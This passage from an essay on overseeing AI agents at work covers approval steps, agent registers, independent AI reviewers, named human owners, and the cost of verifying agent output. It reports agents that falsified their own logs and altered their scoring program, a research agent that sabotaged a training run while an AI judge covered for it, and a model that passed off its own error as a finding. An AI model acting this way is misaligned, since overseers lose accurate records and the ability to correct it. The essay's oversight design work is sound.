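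*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 63% said they required approval or a warning before agents took risky actions, and 53% said they restricted what agents could access. Only 20% said they logged or audited what agents did, which is surprising because a log takes little effort to keep and may be the only way to find out what happened. These figures are self-reported and don't show whether the practices prevent accidents.

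Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Can Say No?* that the system watching an agent should write the activity log, never the agent itself. They cite the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which agents falsified their own logs and altered the program that scored them.

An approval step can also fail to stop unapproved actions. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make alone. An audit found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, so an action could go ahead without anyone approving it. A manager can test an approval step by rejecting a harmless action and checking whether it happens anyway, then repeating the test with parts of the system switched off.

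Permissions do nothing about bad work within the permitted limits. For example, the agent that counted each contract on the day of signing was permitted to read the database and write a report.

### Engineered heterogeneity

A scientist who thinks about loosening a check knows that a colleague might notice. DeBardeleben proposes building some of that scrutiny into how a company uses agents, and calls this "engineered heterogeneity". The process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Accounts departments have long followed the same principle, such as when they don't let the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice also approve the payment.

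In his example of a crashed physics simulation, one agent proposes a change to make the run finish. A critic examines the change and the diagnostic data behind it. A set of rules holds sensitive changes for further approval, and the agent that carries out the change can work only in a restricted area. Later, an auditor reads the whole record. The auditor matters because an agent could weaken one check on Monday and gain access to one more folder on Tuesday, and each step might look reasonable by itself.

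AI models can fill all the roles, but a second copy of the same model with the same files adds little independent checking, because the two copies' errors are correlated. A second model is an independent check on a particular error only if it has a good chance of catching that error when the first model has made it. DeBardeleben says the reviewer needs a different task or independent information, and sometimes a separately built system. The strongest arrangement is a separately built reviewer with different information and separate authority.

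Giving the reviewer different information is probably the most useful of these for office work. A second agent with the company's accounting policy can catch a wrong definition of revenue even if it runs on the same model, while an agent from another vendor with only the sales database may well repeat the mistake. Asking the reviewer whether the report is good invites agreement, but asking it to calculate the northern total itself from the invoices produces a number to compare with the report's. The review is only advisory if the first agent can ignore the objection.

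A manager can use an agent's past mistakes to measure how independent a second model is as a checker. Suppose the second model catches 90% of the errors that people plant in reports, but only two of ten errors that the agent actually made. The two-in-ten rate is the relevant one for checking that agent, though ten errors are too few to measure it precisely.

Anthropic's simulated tests, which DeBardeleben cites, produced an extreme case of a check that wasn't independent. A research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

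DeBardeleben's laboratory, Los Alamos, has software that runs an "agent symposium". Several agents, which can run on models from different companies, do the same task separately. They then review one another's answers and revise their own, and an organiser combines the results. The software records the whole sequence, so a person can see where the agents disagreed. DeBardeleben considers this disagreement the main benefit, but he gives no figures for how many errors it catches. He also warns that models from different companies share many failures because developers train them on similar material in similar ways.

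### A person who can refuse

After the automated checks, someone still has to accept or reject the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision to have a named owner, including the decision to leave an agent running. For each agent, their proposed register lists an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. They cite a vendor's survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. They say this figure is rough, and their register is untested.

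Governance staff have similar worries. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want every problem to have a clear human owner, but say companies can struggle to oversee each agent and its decisions.

A person named on a form as the overseer must also meet four conditions for the oversight to be effective, according to a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024) that Jarmak uses. The person must be able to stop or change the action, must see the relevant evidence in time, must be free to use their own judgement, and must intend to do the job and be prepared for it. Someone with 200 approvals to get through by lunchtime is not free to use their own judgement, even if they meet the other three conditions.

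These conditions are hard to meet. Green (2022) compared 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally can't perform the role the policies give them. Jarmak notes that conditions may be better in code review, because the reviewer can inspect the exact change, test it and delay it. She also grades the evidence for her own advice, and finds no strong study to support her recommendations on approval steps or on matching responsibility to control.

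If the named owner can't stop the work, the company can either give them the authority or make someone who already has it responsible. The owner may also need protection from colleagues who want the work sooner. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would likewise judge the owner by how they made the decision, given what they knew at the time, rather than by how it turned out. Judging only by results encourages people to avoid difficult work, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep their death rate down.

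### The revenue report, step by step

The finance manager can now put the substitutes together for next quarter's report. The times and numbers here are only illustrative.

1. The manager becomes the named owner. The finance director agrees that the manager may hold the report back if it fails a check, even if that means missing Thursday's deadline.
2. The register entry says that the agent prepares quarterly revenue reports. The agent can read the contracts, invoices and sales database and write in one folder. It can't change the ledger or send email, and its access expires after the next report.
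3. Two candidate models each prepare reports for four past quarters, three times each, without access to the finished versions. The manager compares the totals with the correct ones and keeps the better model.
4. The manager writes the brief, including how to count revenue, and asks for a list of every file the agent couldn't open and every figure it estimated.
5. Before drawing any charts, the agent stops and sends its definition of revenue and the total for the north.
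6. A second agent gets the accounting policy and the invoices but not the first agent's report. It calculates the regional totals itself and lists the contracts where the two disagree.
7. The manager settles the disagreements and checks 20 random contracts by hand. The manager also asks which five customers contributed most to each region's growth.
8. The manager sends the report to the finance director and records who checked what.

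The trial, the early checkpoint, the second agent and the hand-checked sample can each expose the mistake if the agent counts each contract on the day it was signed. If a September file won't open, it should appear on the agent's list. If the agent leaves it out, the second agent's total will probably differ. These checks work because the report has a right answer and the manager can easily correct it before the director reads it.

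A new exception, like last quarter's early renewal, is harder to catch. Both agents may treat the customer correctly under the company's rules and still mislead the reader about the north. The list of the five largest contributors is meant to show that customer's name to the manager, the only person who knows the background. If a colleague signs off the report while the manager is on holiday, this check may well fail.

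### A question with no answer key

Later in the year, the same manager asks an agent why more small customers are cancelling and what the company should do. The agent analyses three years of records with a statistical method the manager has never used. It concludes that the spring price rise caused most of the cancellations and recommends reversing it. The report is clear, and the agent knows more statistics than anyone in the department.

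Acceptance tests mostly fail here. The manager can confirm that the percentages match the data, but the percentages also matched in Epoch's pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra presented its own setup mistake as a finding. No column in the database shows whether the price rise caused the cancellations, and a competitor may have caused them by launching a cheaper product in the same month.

Trial tasks are also much weaker. The company has years of revenue totals but perhaps two or three past investigations whose conclusions were later confirmed. An agent's success on those would be weak evidence that it could handle a new question. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones, so good results on revenue reports would be weak evidence too.

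A second model can still help by suggesting other explanations, and a symposium would probably produce several. But if the models disagree, the manager doesn't know enough to tell which is right. If they agree, they may share an assumption from their training. The manager also has no equivalent of the accounting policy to give the second agent, because nobody has written down why customers leave.

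Permissions still protect the database, but the main danger is now what people do with the conclusion. The company can restore a deleted file more easily than it can raise a price again after announcing a cut. The approval that matters is therefore the one for the price change, which the manager may be able to make easier to undo. The company could offer the old price to a random tenth of small customers for three months and see whether fewer of them cancel. The manager could then judge the result of the test instead of relying on an argument they aren't able to evaluate.

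Osmani recommends using agents to explore options for major design decisions but leaving the decisions to people. He also suggests setting "kill criteria", or deciding before the work starts what would make you stop. For example, the manager could write down that the price explanation fails if customers on fixed-price contracts cancelled just as often. This advice is sensible, but Osmani bases it on experience, not measurements.

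Of these substitutes, the named owner fails most seriously. The manager has the authority to refuse the report but doesn't know enough to decide whether to refuse it. The company can ask a statistician to review it, and MIT Sloan's advice to reward experts for validating agents' work would apply, but the review may use up the savings from using an agent. Tomašev and colleagues say that work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. They add that in critical areas, the cost of monitoring can make a human the cheaper choice.

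Suppose an agent's analysis costs $100 and a careful review takes a statistician 15 hours at $120 an hour, for a total of $1,900. A trusted human researcher might take 20 hours at $70 an hour, with a two-hour review by the same statistician, for a total of $1,640. The human costs less only because the company accepts a lighter review, which it does because the researcher has a reputation and career to protect. Managers have always hired people who know more than they do, and this is reasonable largely because of pay, reputation and accountability. Their absence therefore matters most when an agent does work that the manager knows less about.

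### Trust that has to start again

The substitutes take time even when they work. The revenue report takes perhaps two hours of the manager's time each quarter, plus a day or so to set up the trial and the permissions. That is still worthwhile if an analyst would need 16 hours, but it is less worthwhile for a half-hour job, and becomes less so as the amount of work grows. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

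People also dislike controls that make them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that forced 199 participants to think for themselves before accepting an AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. Workers who have to use these controls every day may therefore press the company to drop the ones that work best.

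After a human analyst has done good work for two years, a manager can trust the analyst's reports enough to read them quickly, and probably extends that trust to jobs the analyst has never done. The trust rests partly on the analyst's results and partly on the manager's knowledge that the analyst would hate to lose it.

Several of these sources propose loosening controls as the agents prove reliable. The Singapore Consensus says that companies can relax approval requirements this way. *PegasusAI Studio* would let agents resubmit a repaired job unattended only after evidence that they can do this without human correction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening authority for one type of action at a time, because hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. It cites one practitioner's suggestion to widen authority once people have approved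 about 95% of proposals without changes, but notes that no measurement supports this number. For some irreversible actions, it would always require human approval, however good the agent's record.

Managers can establish an agent's reliability sooner on tasks it does often. By the same rule of thumb that gave 1.5% for 200 correct regional reports (3 ÷ 200), if an agent sorts 1,000 invoices a week without a mistake and someone checks them all, three weeks is enough to show an error rate below one in 1,000. For a quarterly report, it takes 60 correct reports, or 15 years, to show an error rate below 5%. The vendor will have replaced the model many times by then, and each replacement puts the old record in doubt.

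The manager can shorten the wait by having a new model redo the reports from 20 past quarters in an afternoon, which would be unreasonable to ask of each new analyst. If the model gets all 20 right, its error rate on reports like those is probably below about 15%. That is good enough to let it draft the next report, but the manager would still have to check the draft before the finance director uses it to decide whom to hire.
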